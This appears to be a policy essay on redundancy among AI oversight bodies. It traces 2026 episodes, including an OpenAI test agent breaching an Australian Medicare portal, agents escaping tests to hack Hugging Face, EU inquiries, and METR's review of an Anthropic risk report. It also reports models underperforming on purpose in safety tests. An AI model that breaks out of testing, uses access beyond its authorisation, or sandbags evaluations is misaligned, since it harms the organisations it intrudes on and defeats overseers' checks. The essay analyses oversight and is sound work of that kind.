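| Weak | Different | Climate change | Moderate compliance, and new institutions that compete with old ones |
| Weak | Similar | Biodiversity | Conflicting rules, weak compliance, and states that choose the most convenient forum |

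The expectations concern whether states comply and what they do when dissatisfied, so good compliance in this table doesn't mean that few dangers go unnoticed. In financial regulation, for example, separate bodies deal with banking, securities and accounting, and a board set up in 2009 mediates between them. If the banking experts miss a danger, the accounting experts are unlikely to catch it. Henning and Pratt also note that the specialisms may lag behind merging markets, which could leave a new product in a gap between two of them.

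In peacekeeping, the United Nations is closer to a lead body, with 13 regional organisations as backups. These organisations can also send peacekeepers, and they increasingly seek the Security Council's authorisation. The arrangement still produced disputes over Libya in 2011 and Mali in 2012–2013.

AI governance mostly falls in the same category as biodiversity governance, since Geith and colleagues found no hierarchy among AI institutions and only a weak division of labour. But the category varies between steps of governance. Several institutes can assess a model, while only the EU's AI Office can order one off the European market, so it is better to classify each step separately.

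Overlap between similar institutions does not always lower standards. Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom?*, found that overlap was associated with deeper changes in national policy in election monitoring but had no discernible effect in development finance. He attributes the difference to what states get in return. A strict monitor's approval is worth more to a government than a lenient one's, whereas a loan is worth about the same from any bank. AI developers would likewise have a reason to seek the strictest tester if customers or insurers valued its approval more. If approval from any tester gave access to the same market, as approval from any one country did for cars in Europe, developers would do better to choose the most lenient.

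### Complexes that include private bodies

Many of the organisations that test AI or set standards for it are private. Abbott and Faude (2021), in *Hybrid institutional complexes in global governance*, argue that institutions specialise more and overlap less in a mixture of treaties, official networks, partnerships and private bodies than in a set of treaties alone. Only some institutions can bind states, while others finance projects or certify companies, so they have less reason to claim the same authority. Weaker institutions also tend to follow stronger ones.

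This implies that a long list of AI bodies will contain fewer backups than it seems. Abbott and Faude accept that diversity limits full redundancy, but they expect a diverse set of institutions to be resilient anyway, because institutions that tackle a problem in different ways can partly substitute for one another. For example, after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty, others founded the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. It filled part of the gap, but certification is voluntary. Similarly, a private laboratory could discover a danger in an AI model that a government institute missed, but it couldn't order a recall.

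Their claims are conjectures, which they illustrate with examples but leave others to test. They also warn that softer institutions can weaken the case for a treaty. Floridi similarly fears that declarations take the place of binding rules.

### Borrowed standards and shared tests in AI

Some reliance is written into law. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Authorities can still investigate, but they have less reason to, and a danger that the standard leaves out could get past the authorities of all 27 member countries.

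California's 2025 law on the most capable models lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The federal rule need not require developers to report to California, so the state could lose its independent source of information about incidents and have to rely on the federal government to pass reports on.

AI institutes have so far shared testing methods more than judgments. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that their international network dropped "safety institutes" from its name in December 2025 and concentrated on the science of measurement. The network's guide to common practice, NAAIMES (2026), covers tests in which software grades a model's answers, often using another language model. It explains how to design the test, draw out the model's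 full abilities, and find errors in the code.

Common methods make it easier to compare two institutes' results, so a disagreement is more likely to expose a mistake. They also make it more likely that both institutes overlook the same thing. For example, if both used the same language model as the grader and that model missed a dangerous answer, both would pass the model under test. The second check would be more likely to catch what the first missed if the institutes agreed on how to report results but chose different graders and questions.

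The network's first joint test kept some of this diversity. According to NIST, the US standards agency, members ran one model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and recorded their methods so that they could discuss how differences affected the results. A fault in one platform could then show up as a difference between their results. A third exercise, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the exercise aimed to build better, shared ways to test agents. These exercises were practice in testing methods. If governments later used a joint test to judge a model, it would count as one check, however many signed the report, unless each had reached its own result first.

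Reliance can also spread through shared tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider it a success that non-profit groups around the world use the British institute's testing software, and that ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help. The software probably improves the work of groups that could not have built their own, but one undetected bug in it could affect testers who have never worked together.

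### When the second tester had no model to test

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports an official's explanation that the companies were American and the government wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

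This had the same effect on redundancy as deference, though it was not deference in Pratt's sense because the British had not chosen to trust the American tests. Some American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1, and no institute outside the United States could check it. Testing in sequence would have kept both checks if the British had received the model before anyone used it, and preferably before they saw the American conclusions.

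By 11 October the White House had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He cautioned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on someone else's technology can't assume any such outcome is permanent. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so its check could disappear again in the same way.

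### Reports that many governments read

A government that reads the *International AI Safety Report* keeps an independent check only if it also runs its own tests.

The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) points to evidence that some models have begun to underperform on purpose during safety tests. Such a model could deceive several institutes at once, even if none of them had deferred to another. If governments all responded by adopting the same new test for underperformance, a model that could evade it in one country could evade it in the others.

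## Tracing which bodies acted on AI incidents and risk reports in 2026

Three episodes from 2026 left enough dated evidence to trace whether anybody did the work, which Pratt's documents can't show. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, the European Commission questioned two developers about agents that had escaped from tests, and an outside group reviewed an Anthropic risk report.

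A body's response to an incident or risk report can fall into one of four classes. It may have made an independent second check, using its own evidence or at least its own judgment. It may have repeated another body's work too late to change anything. It may have known of the problem but waited for another body to act. Or it may have lacked the information. Because agencies often work in private, public silence is compatible with all four and is not enough to show that two bodies were deferring to each other.

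### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI was testing the model internally and had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The portal holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. Little harm seems to have followed, but the response shows how slowly news of an escaped agent can spread.

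OpenAI was the first to know about the Medicare breach. In July it disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it then searched its records for similar incidents. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 1 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing The Guardian Australia, reports that the company was criticised for not raising the breach at that meeting. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

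At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and began to deal with the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness and reported the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-intelligence agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and several specialist bodies heard only on about 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

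| Body | What it could or had to do | When it learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tell Australia, at its own discretion | By 12 August | E-mailed Services Australia on 10 September |
| Services Australia | Secure its portal | 11 September | Confirmed the weakness, began repairs and told the Signals Directorate |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Help defend government systems | 15 September | Helped to investigate |
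| National Cyber Security Coordinator | Coordinate the response to a serious incident | About 19 September | Unclear |
| AI Safety Institute | Test models and advise | About 19 September | Unclear |
| Prime minister's office | Confront the company, order a review and propose laws | About 19 September | All three by 10 November |
| Australian Federal Police | Investigate crimes | By 24 September | Had opened no investigation by early November |

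The AI Safety Institute was one of the last bodies to hear about the escaped agent, though it seems the obvious one to lead on such a case. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes it as an advisory body without statutory powers, so telling it earlier would have added expertise but no authority. The American and British institutes can't give orders about a company's internal tests either. News coverage concentrated on Canberra, and it is unclear whether OpenAI told those two institutes.

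### Where the 92 days went

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. Apparently nobody knew about it for roughly the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it sent the e-mail, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The 54 days are a clear case of missing information. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Albanese said the portal's defences had repeatedly denied the agent access, and that he wanted to know why government systems had still failed to detect the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia would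 still have missed the intrusion if it had been the only Australian body with any responsibility for the portal, so overlap did not cause the failure to detect it.

The agent had first tried and failed to get past the controls of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which publishes health statistics, so a second agency might have raised the alarm. A warning from the institute would probably have come too late to protect the Medicare portal that night, but it could have started an investigation in June. It isn't known whether anyone there noticed the attempts.

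OpenAI attributed its 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. There is no sign that OpenAI expected somebody else to tell Australia, so the delay doesn't count as waiting in the sense used here. Kwon later said that it would have been better to pass on partial information. Earlier warnings bring more false alarms, but an agency can check its own logs while the developer is still investigating.

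Such delays are common outside AI. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of how promptly Services Australia, the agency affected by OpenAI's slow disclosure, told the privacy regulator about breaches of personal data. Of its 165 notifications over seven years, 117 came 50 days or more after it had learned of the incident, so it had often been slower than OpenAI.

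The first account was also incomplete or wrong about credentials, such as passwords or keys. The e-mail of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but the company's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The word may have different meanings in the two texts, or the review may have found more in between. An agency that relied on the e-mail alone could have left those credentials in use.

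A faster agent could have done a lot during the nine days inside the government, even though they seem short compared with the rest. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between discovering a software weakness and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The e-mail about the weakness in this case went unread for more than three times that long.

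### Police, prosecution and the new reporting duty

The police came closest to waiting for another body to act. The task force that Albanese set up in September was to consider whether to refer the matter to them, and the Federal Police later told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Everyone involved knew about the breach by then. Head Topics reports, however, that the agent had broken no current law. If so, a formal report would probably have had no effect, and the obstacle was the lack of a suitable offence. But soon after the announcement, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought that governments should consider enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones.

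On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* lists compulsory reporting and a new regulator that can impose penalties and test models independently. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which should weaken the incentive to delay reporting until an internal investigation is finished.

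The government hasn't said how long companies will have. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) compares the idea with an existing Australian rule that firms must disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. Under a 72-hour limit running from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because a developer can only report what it has found.

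Finding incidents takes resources that few public bodies have. In the week before Kwon's testimony, OpenAI said its search covered about 50 petabytes of data and was costing more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company was checking tests dating back to November 2025. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

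Those organisations could supply a real figure for how often a victim notices an agent without help, which the earlier calculations had to make up. Suppose OpenAI found 100 incidents and the victims had already noticed 20 of them, which suggests that victims notice about 20% of incidents. If victims had noticed 30 in all, including ten that OpenAI missed, the total would be about 150 (30 ÷ 0.2), and both OpenAI and the victims would have missed about 40. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many animals turn up in both of two separate catches. The estimate would be too low if the same incidents were easier for both OpenAI and the victims to spot, which is Littlewood's problem of hard cases.

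### The European Commission's questions

The Commission has much stronger powers than any Australian body had, but whether they cover a test that goes wrong is disputed. Soon after OpenAI's July disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened the Act's scientific panel, and the AI Office then sent both companies questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

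OpenAI and Anthropic each received two sets of questions, and their replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Virkkunen had already confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the Commission was investigating both companies, according to Punto Informatico, but by 4 December the Commission had neither opened formal proceedings nor imposed a penalty.

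The Commission asked, among other things, how many incidents had occurred and whether any had affected organisations in the EU. More than two months after the first disclosures, it was evidently still relying on the developers for a full list of EU victims.

Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, so an agent that escapes from a test of an unreleased model is outside the law. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the case of Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escape could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. KultureGeek points to Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use.

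The official's argument depends on where the effects occur. It covers an attack on a company that does business in Europe, but not the Medicare breach, which affected Australian government websites. The argument from Article 55 doesn't depend on a European victim in the same way, but it is weaker when the developer never intends to sell the model. OpenAI described the model in the Medicare case as experimental and not intended for release, so a court would have to decide whether the duty to assess risks covers such a model. Companies have good reason to contest both arguments, and regulators outside Europe can't rely on either.

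The Commission had acted late, and as of early December its action was not yet an independent check because it was only assessing the companies' own answers. The action would become one if the AI Office examined the models or their logs itself. It did not duplicate Australia's review, which covered Australia's own websites and laws. The gap of about ten weeks between the July disclosures and the panel's meeting could be due to new powers, legal doubts or work out of public view. None of these explanations suggests that the Commission was waiting for another regulator.

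### METR's second look at Anthropic's risk report

The third episode concerned a risk that had not yet caused an incident. If AI speeds up AI research enough, dangerous abilities could appear faster than companies or governments can prepare for them. Anthropic assesses this risk in its risk reports, which METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, has reviewed. METR (2026) found in May that the section on this risk in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the section relied on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

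In its August report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR also compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

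"Not yet twice as fast" and "about twice as fast" don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, and METR compared the present pace with an earlier one. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than double. This calculation is rough, partly because Anthropic was already using some AI in the earlier period, but it shows that the headline figure alone can't establish that the August report was misleading.

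Some of METR's evidence is also newer than that report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that METR had data on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The finding of understatement therefore rests mainly on the private version and the internal data, which few people outside the company have seen.

METR's most useful addition was its inclusion of unreleased models. In its published document on Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. With the newer models included, METR put it at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The difference is small relative to the uncertainty, but outsiders couldn't have calculated the higher figure. METR also ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, and it gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made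 them up to 12 times as productive. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic invited METR, supplied the data and kept the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. In its summary, reposted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR reported that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

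Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the company redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The safety argument is reasonable, since helping other developers move faster could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell how much each reason contributed.

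METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but developers give it model access and free computing credits. A company that disliked METR's findings could stop cooperating, much as Anthropic withheld a model from the British institute in September. The terms improved in one respect on 15 October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly like that of its own risk assessors, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. They can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This arrangement is separate from the acceleration study, so it doesn't restore the missing evidence.

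METR gave Anthropic's judgment a second, independent check, but it relied mostly on Anthropic's evidence, so false or missing internal data could have misled both. METR disagreed with the company in May and again in November, which is better evidence of independence than a formal guarantee. Its check may also be less separate from official ones than it looks, because METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, works with the British institute and has investigated the Hugging Face incident. If all three bodies someday cite the same METR finding, an analyst should count it once.

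### How the episodes fit the coordination gap

Isaak Mengesha published *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* in March 2026, before any of these incidents. It argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how companies and governments should respond together when prevention fails. There is no agreed way to pass on a warning, and each body does not know what the others would do if they received one. Mengesha blames incentives, because everyone benefits from preparation while the burden falls on whoever has to slow down or keep staff in reserve.

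The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of possible emergencies, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a response plan for them. Each plan would specify what would trigger action, what the filer would then do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and run exercises to test the plans. Filers might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act.

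The diagnosis fits the Medicare breach well from the moment OpenAI found it. To plan for a scenario in which an agent got into a foreign government's computers, OpenAI would have had to name the office it would call and set a deadline. Services Australia would have had to say who would read the message and whom they would tell next. Someone comparing the two plans could have noticed that an urgent warning would go to an inbox that staff read once a day. But even if the plans had removed every delay after 12 August, they would have saved only 38 of the 92 days. Mengesha treats monitoring as a necessary condition and concentrates on what happens after it works, but monitoring was the slowest part of this case.

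A registry can't settle the European dispute about legal authority, but it could have brought it out earlier. If the Commission had filed its reading of the research exemption in advance, the companies would have known which escapes it expected them to report, or could have challenged the reading in court before an emergency.

METR's finding fits least well because the evidence was secret and the measurement was disputed. Mengesha suggests tiered access, in which only the relevant bodies see sensitive filings. This might let a public authority read what Anthropic redacted without revealing it to competitors. Plans could also specify what a government would do if a trusted assessor found that the pace of AI research had doubled, since METR can publish such a finding but has no power to act on it.

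Mengesha thinks openness about plans might greatly improve coordination even without legal commitments. The Medicare breach gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI chose to tell Australia but took at least 29 days to do so, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report. The breach doesn't test Mengesha's claim directly, because no registry existed and OpenAI had made no public promise to break. Mengesha also warns that organisations may file plans they can't carry out, or treat filing as preparation enough. Sending an unannounced test message to each address in the plans would reveal some of these problems. In Services Australia's case, it would have shown within two days how long an urgent warning sat unread.

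## Choosing how many bodies to have and dividing their duties

The calculations so far leave out false alarms. A second body with the power to stop a company will catch some dangers that the first misses, but it will also stop some safe projects that the first would have allowed. The best number of bodies therefore depends on how they combine their decisions and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

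### Misses and false alarms

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at the company that made its boosters had warned that cold might stop the rubber seals from working, but managers went ahead with the launch. NASA could err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by grounding a safe one. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's theory of redundancy to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the accident.

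An extra body can make one type of error, missed dangers or false alarms, rarer and the other more common. Suppose each body independently misses 20% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe cases.

| Who can order a stop | Dangers missed | Safe cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 5% |
| Either of two bodies | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two bodies, only if both agree | 36% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three bodies | 10.4% | 0.7% |
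| Any one of three bodies | 0.8% | 14.3% |

If two bodies must agree before anyone acts, a danger gets through whenever either misses it, so together they miss more dangers than one body would alone. Requiring two of three bodies to agree leads to fewer missed dangers and fewer false alarms than relying on a single body. That advantage shrinks if the three bodies tend to make the same mistakes, and it disappears if they always do.

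A law's wording can make it hard to tell whether one body can stop a model alone or both must agree. If both must approve a model before its release, either can stop it, and few dangerous models are released. But if both must approve an order to withdraw the model, either can keep it in use by refusing. An analyst should therefore ask what happens to the model when one body objects and the other doesn't.

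To choose between the rules, weigh each mistake by how often it happens and how much harm it does:

expected harm = d × (miss rate) × (harm of a miss) + (1 − d) × (false-alarm rate) × (harm of a false alarm),

where d is the share of cases that are dangerous. If one model in 100 is dangerous, requiring both of two bodies to agree is best only when a miss does less than about twice the harm of a false alarm. Two of three is best from there up to about 140 times. Beyond that, it is better to let any one body act. A pandemic would do far more than 140 times the harm of delaying a product for a month, so one body should be able to stop a model that might help to start one. If only one model in 10,000 were dangerous, the threshold would be about 14,000 times, which a pandemic would probably still exceed.

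Letting either of two bodies stop a model produces many false alarms. If they review 10,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, they will stop 96 dangerous models and about 965 safe ones. With about ten safe models stopped for every dangerous one, developers will challenge the orders and officials may stop taking them seriously. Three bodies using the two-of-three rule would stop about 90 dangerous models and 72 safe ones.

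A law could provide most of both benefits by separating a short pause from a lasting ban. Either body could order a pause of, say, a week, which would become a lasting ban only if a fuller review confirmed the danger. If that review missed 2% of real dangers and wrongly confirmed 1% of false alarms, 5.9% of dangers would get through. Nearly 10% of safe models would still be paused for a week, but only 0.1% would face a lasting ban.

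Pausing a test of an unreleased agent does little harm, but pausing a model that hospitals use to read scans could injure patients. Heimann also studied the US Food and Drug Administration in *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies*. The agency faced pressure both to approve new AIDS treatments and to prevent accidents, and delaying a treatment could also kill people. Requiring bodies to agree makes more sense for steps that are themselves dangerous or hard to undo, such as breaking into other people's computers to delete copies of an escaped agent.

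### When a second agency helps the government that creates it

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a government that decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose their own policies or how hard to work, and their aims may differ from the government's. Extra agencies can help when aims differ, but they help less if even one agency wants nearly what the government wants. Several agencies can then achieve less than one because each leaves the effort to the others, much as in the volunteer's dilemma.

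In *Agencies as Adversaries*, the legal scholars Farber and O'Connell (2016) use Ting's work to reject the comparison between agencies and separate aircraft engines, because an agency, unlike an engine, may do less when it expects another to do the work.

Before founding a second AI institute, a government should therefore find out whether officials at the first want to find dangers. If they do, a bigger budget for the first may achieve more. If they are too close to the developers, a second institute with different loyalties could correct for that. Ting also found that extra agencies can be unnecessary if the government can take the job away from the first. A government can do this to its own agencies, but not to another country's regulator.

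Bils (2019) reached a related result in *Policymaking with Multiple Agencies*, which models two agencies gathering costly information that is useful to both. When the agencies disagree strongly about policy, they share information less well but may gather more of it, and a legislature then gets better results by giving both authority. When they largely agree, the legislature may do better to put one in charge, which limits free-riding and duplicate research.

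Both results are mathematical, and neither Ting nor Bils tested them on AI regulators. But they suggest that forced diversity should extend to what officials care about. A cybersecurity agency whose main concern is hospitals would probably make a better backup for the EU's AI Office than a second office with the same mission. The backup would also need a legal duty to share evidence, since agencies with different aims may not share it willingly.

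### What extra bodies cost

Suppose that without any regulator there would be a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe costing $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. One body that misses 20% of dangers reduces the expected loss to $200 million. A second, independent body with the same miss rate reduces it to $40 million, and a third to $8 million. The second body is therefore worth $160 million a year and the third $32 million, before subtracting the cost of running them and of their false alarms.

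If two bodies instead rely on each other and miss 25% of dangers between them, as in the first example of shared responsibility, the expected loss is $250 million, more than with one body. Making the two work independently would save $210 million a year, far more than adding a third. The sums are invented, and money is a poor measure of a pandemic, but independence remains a higher priority than a third body over a wide range of figures.

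Overlap burdens the companies being regulated. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied Chinese public-private partnerships, in which companies build or run public services under contract. Contractors faced a heavier compliance burden where there was more redundancy among government bodies, though each extra body did not add the same amount. Building contracts are very different from AI, but a developer that has to answer four regulators during an emergency will have fewer engineers free to look for the agent. A single report form that all four accept would save work without removing any of the checks.

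A shortage of expert staff limits the number of bodies more than a shortage of money does. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that each separate organisation has to hire machine learning specialists, who are in high demand. Campaign groups and poorer states also struggle to attend meetings all over the world. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while at least a hundred countries had joined none. An eighth initiative might attract only the same seven governments.

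Overlapping bodies can also give conflicting orders. In the early 1980s, one American agency told chocolate makers to fit sound baffling to noisy machinery, while another insisted on stainless steel machines to keep foreign material out of the chocolate. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018) recounts that a White House office eventually had to settle the conflict. No comparable office exists at the international level. From 1987, the ozone treaty encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree to amend it. If an AI agent stole patient records, a privacy regulator might order the developer to delete them at once while the police ordered it to keep everything as evidence.

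Some duplication serves no safety purpose. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, ask whether duplicate military units are identical, and whether the government needs the work of all of them or only the best. American nuclear weapons can travel by bomber, submarine or land-based missile, and any one of these was meant to be enough against the Soviet Union. A good backup regulator likewise uses different methods from the main regulator and is enough on its own. In the 1950s, by contrast, the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, and the two missiles were nearly identical. Blanken and Lepore attribute this to each service's wish to expand.

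Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* traces much duplication in American programmes to Congress, where each committee has its own jurisdiction. Existing overlap is therefore weak evidence that anybody planned it as protection. Anyone proposing a new AI body should be able to name a danger that it would catch and existing bodies would miss.

### Why some conflict between agencies is useful

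Farber and O'Connell think scholars are too quick to praise coordination. Agencies with different missions and sources of information see different flaws in a plan. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Defence officials worried that America's enemies could use the same techniques, and the State Department feared that repressive governments would use them against their own citizens. If one agency had handled security, policing and diplomacy, these objections might never have been heard outside it.

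A company also finds it harder to win over several agencies than one. But Cihon and colleagues add that the most powerful companies and states can afford to send representatives to every forum. Small bodies may be easier to influence for that reason.

The licensing of hydroelectric dams provides some evidence that an agency can improve another agency's decisions by criticizing them, even without a veto. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses the dams, must consult federal and state wildlife agencies and give reasons if it rejects their recommendations. Farber and O'Connell cite a study that found the wildlife agencies often took part and affected the outcome. An AI law could similarly require a regulator to consult a testing institute and publish its reasons for rejecting the institute's advice. This would give advisory bodies such as Britain's more influence without making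 them regulators.

Conflict can also do serious damage. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that adversarial relations between intelligence agencies had hurt national security. Under President Obama, the State Department negotiated with foreign governments to take prisoners from Guantánamo Bay, but the Defense Department had to certify each release. A former State Department official compared dealing with the Pentagon to "punching a pillow", because its officials would raise no counterargument in meetings and then nothing would happen. When every body must agree, any one of them can block a decision by doing nothing. For an emergency stop, the law should let one body go ahead if the other does not respond.

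Farber and O'Connell admit that they can't say in general when conflict between agencies does more good than harm, but they stress that there must be a way to resolve it. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American law on financial regulation, provides two ways. If the securities and futures regulators can't agree on a duty they share, they can ask a council of regulators to mediate. If one thinks the other has intruded on its authority, it can sue in a federal appeals court, which gives no special weight to either side's reading of the law. Both methods are too slow for dealing with an escaped AI agent, so conflicting emergency orders need a temporary rule about which one prevails.

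### One central agency

A single world agency governing AI could not leave work to another body, and no other body could contradict its orders, but it would also have no backup. Cihon and colleagues used the history of international agreements on trade, climate and other issues to work out when centralisation is worthwhile. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree, since nobody expects one institution to govern everything.

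Their main argument for a central agency is that it would have more power. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided measures that might conflict with its rules. A central agency would also be cheaper to join than dozens of separate ones and could make better use of scarce experts. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) offers another argument, using a model of an agency with competing missions. Unclear priorities make such an agency perform worse, but combining the missions can still be better than separating them if the tasks need coordination. In an AI incident, for example, it helps if the people who understand the logs work closely with those who can order the system stopped.

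The first argument against a single AI agency is that it could take too long to set up. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force. Trade talks among 19 countries in 1947 took eight months, while the round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. If an AI agency took as long to set up, the technology would be very different from the one its founders had discussed by the time it started work.

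A central agency may also be brittle. If a company gains undue influence over it, or its mission becomes outdated, the whole system suffers, and an ineffective agency can block a better one. Decentralisation protects against this less than Cihon and colleagues suggest. They say that a decentralised system would fail in the same way only if all its parts failed at once. But bodies that rely on the same developer's evidence can all be wrong together, and if only one of them can order a remedy, its failure alone is enough to make the system fail.

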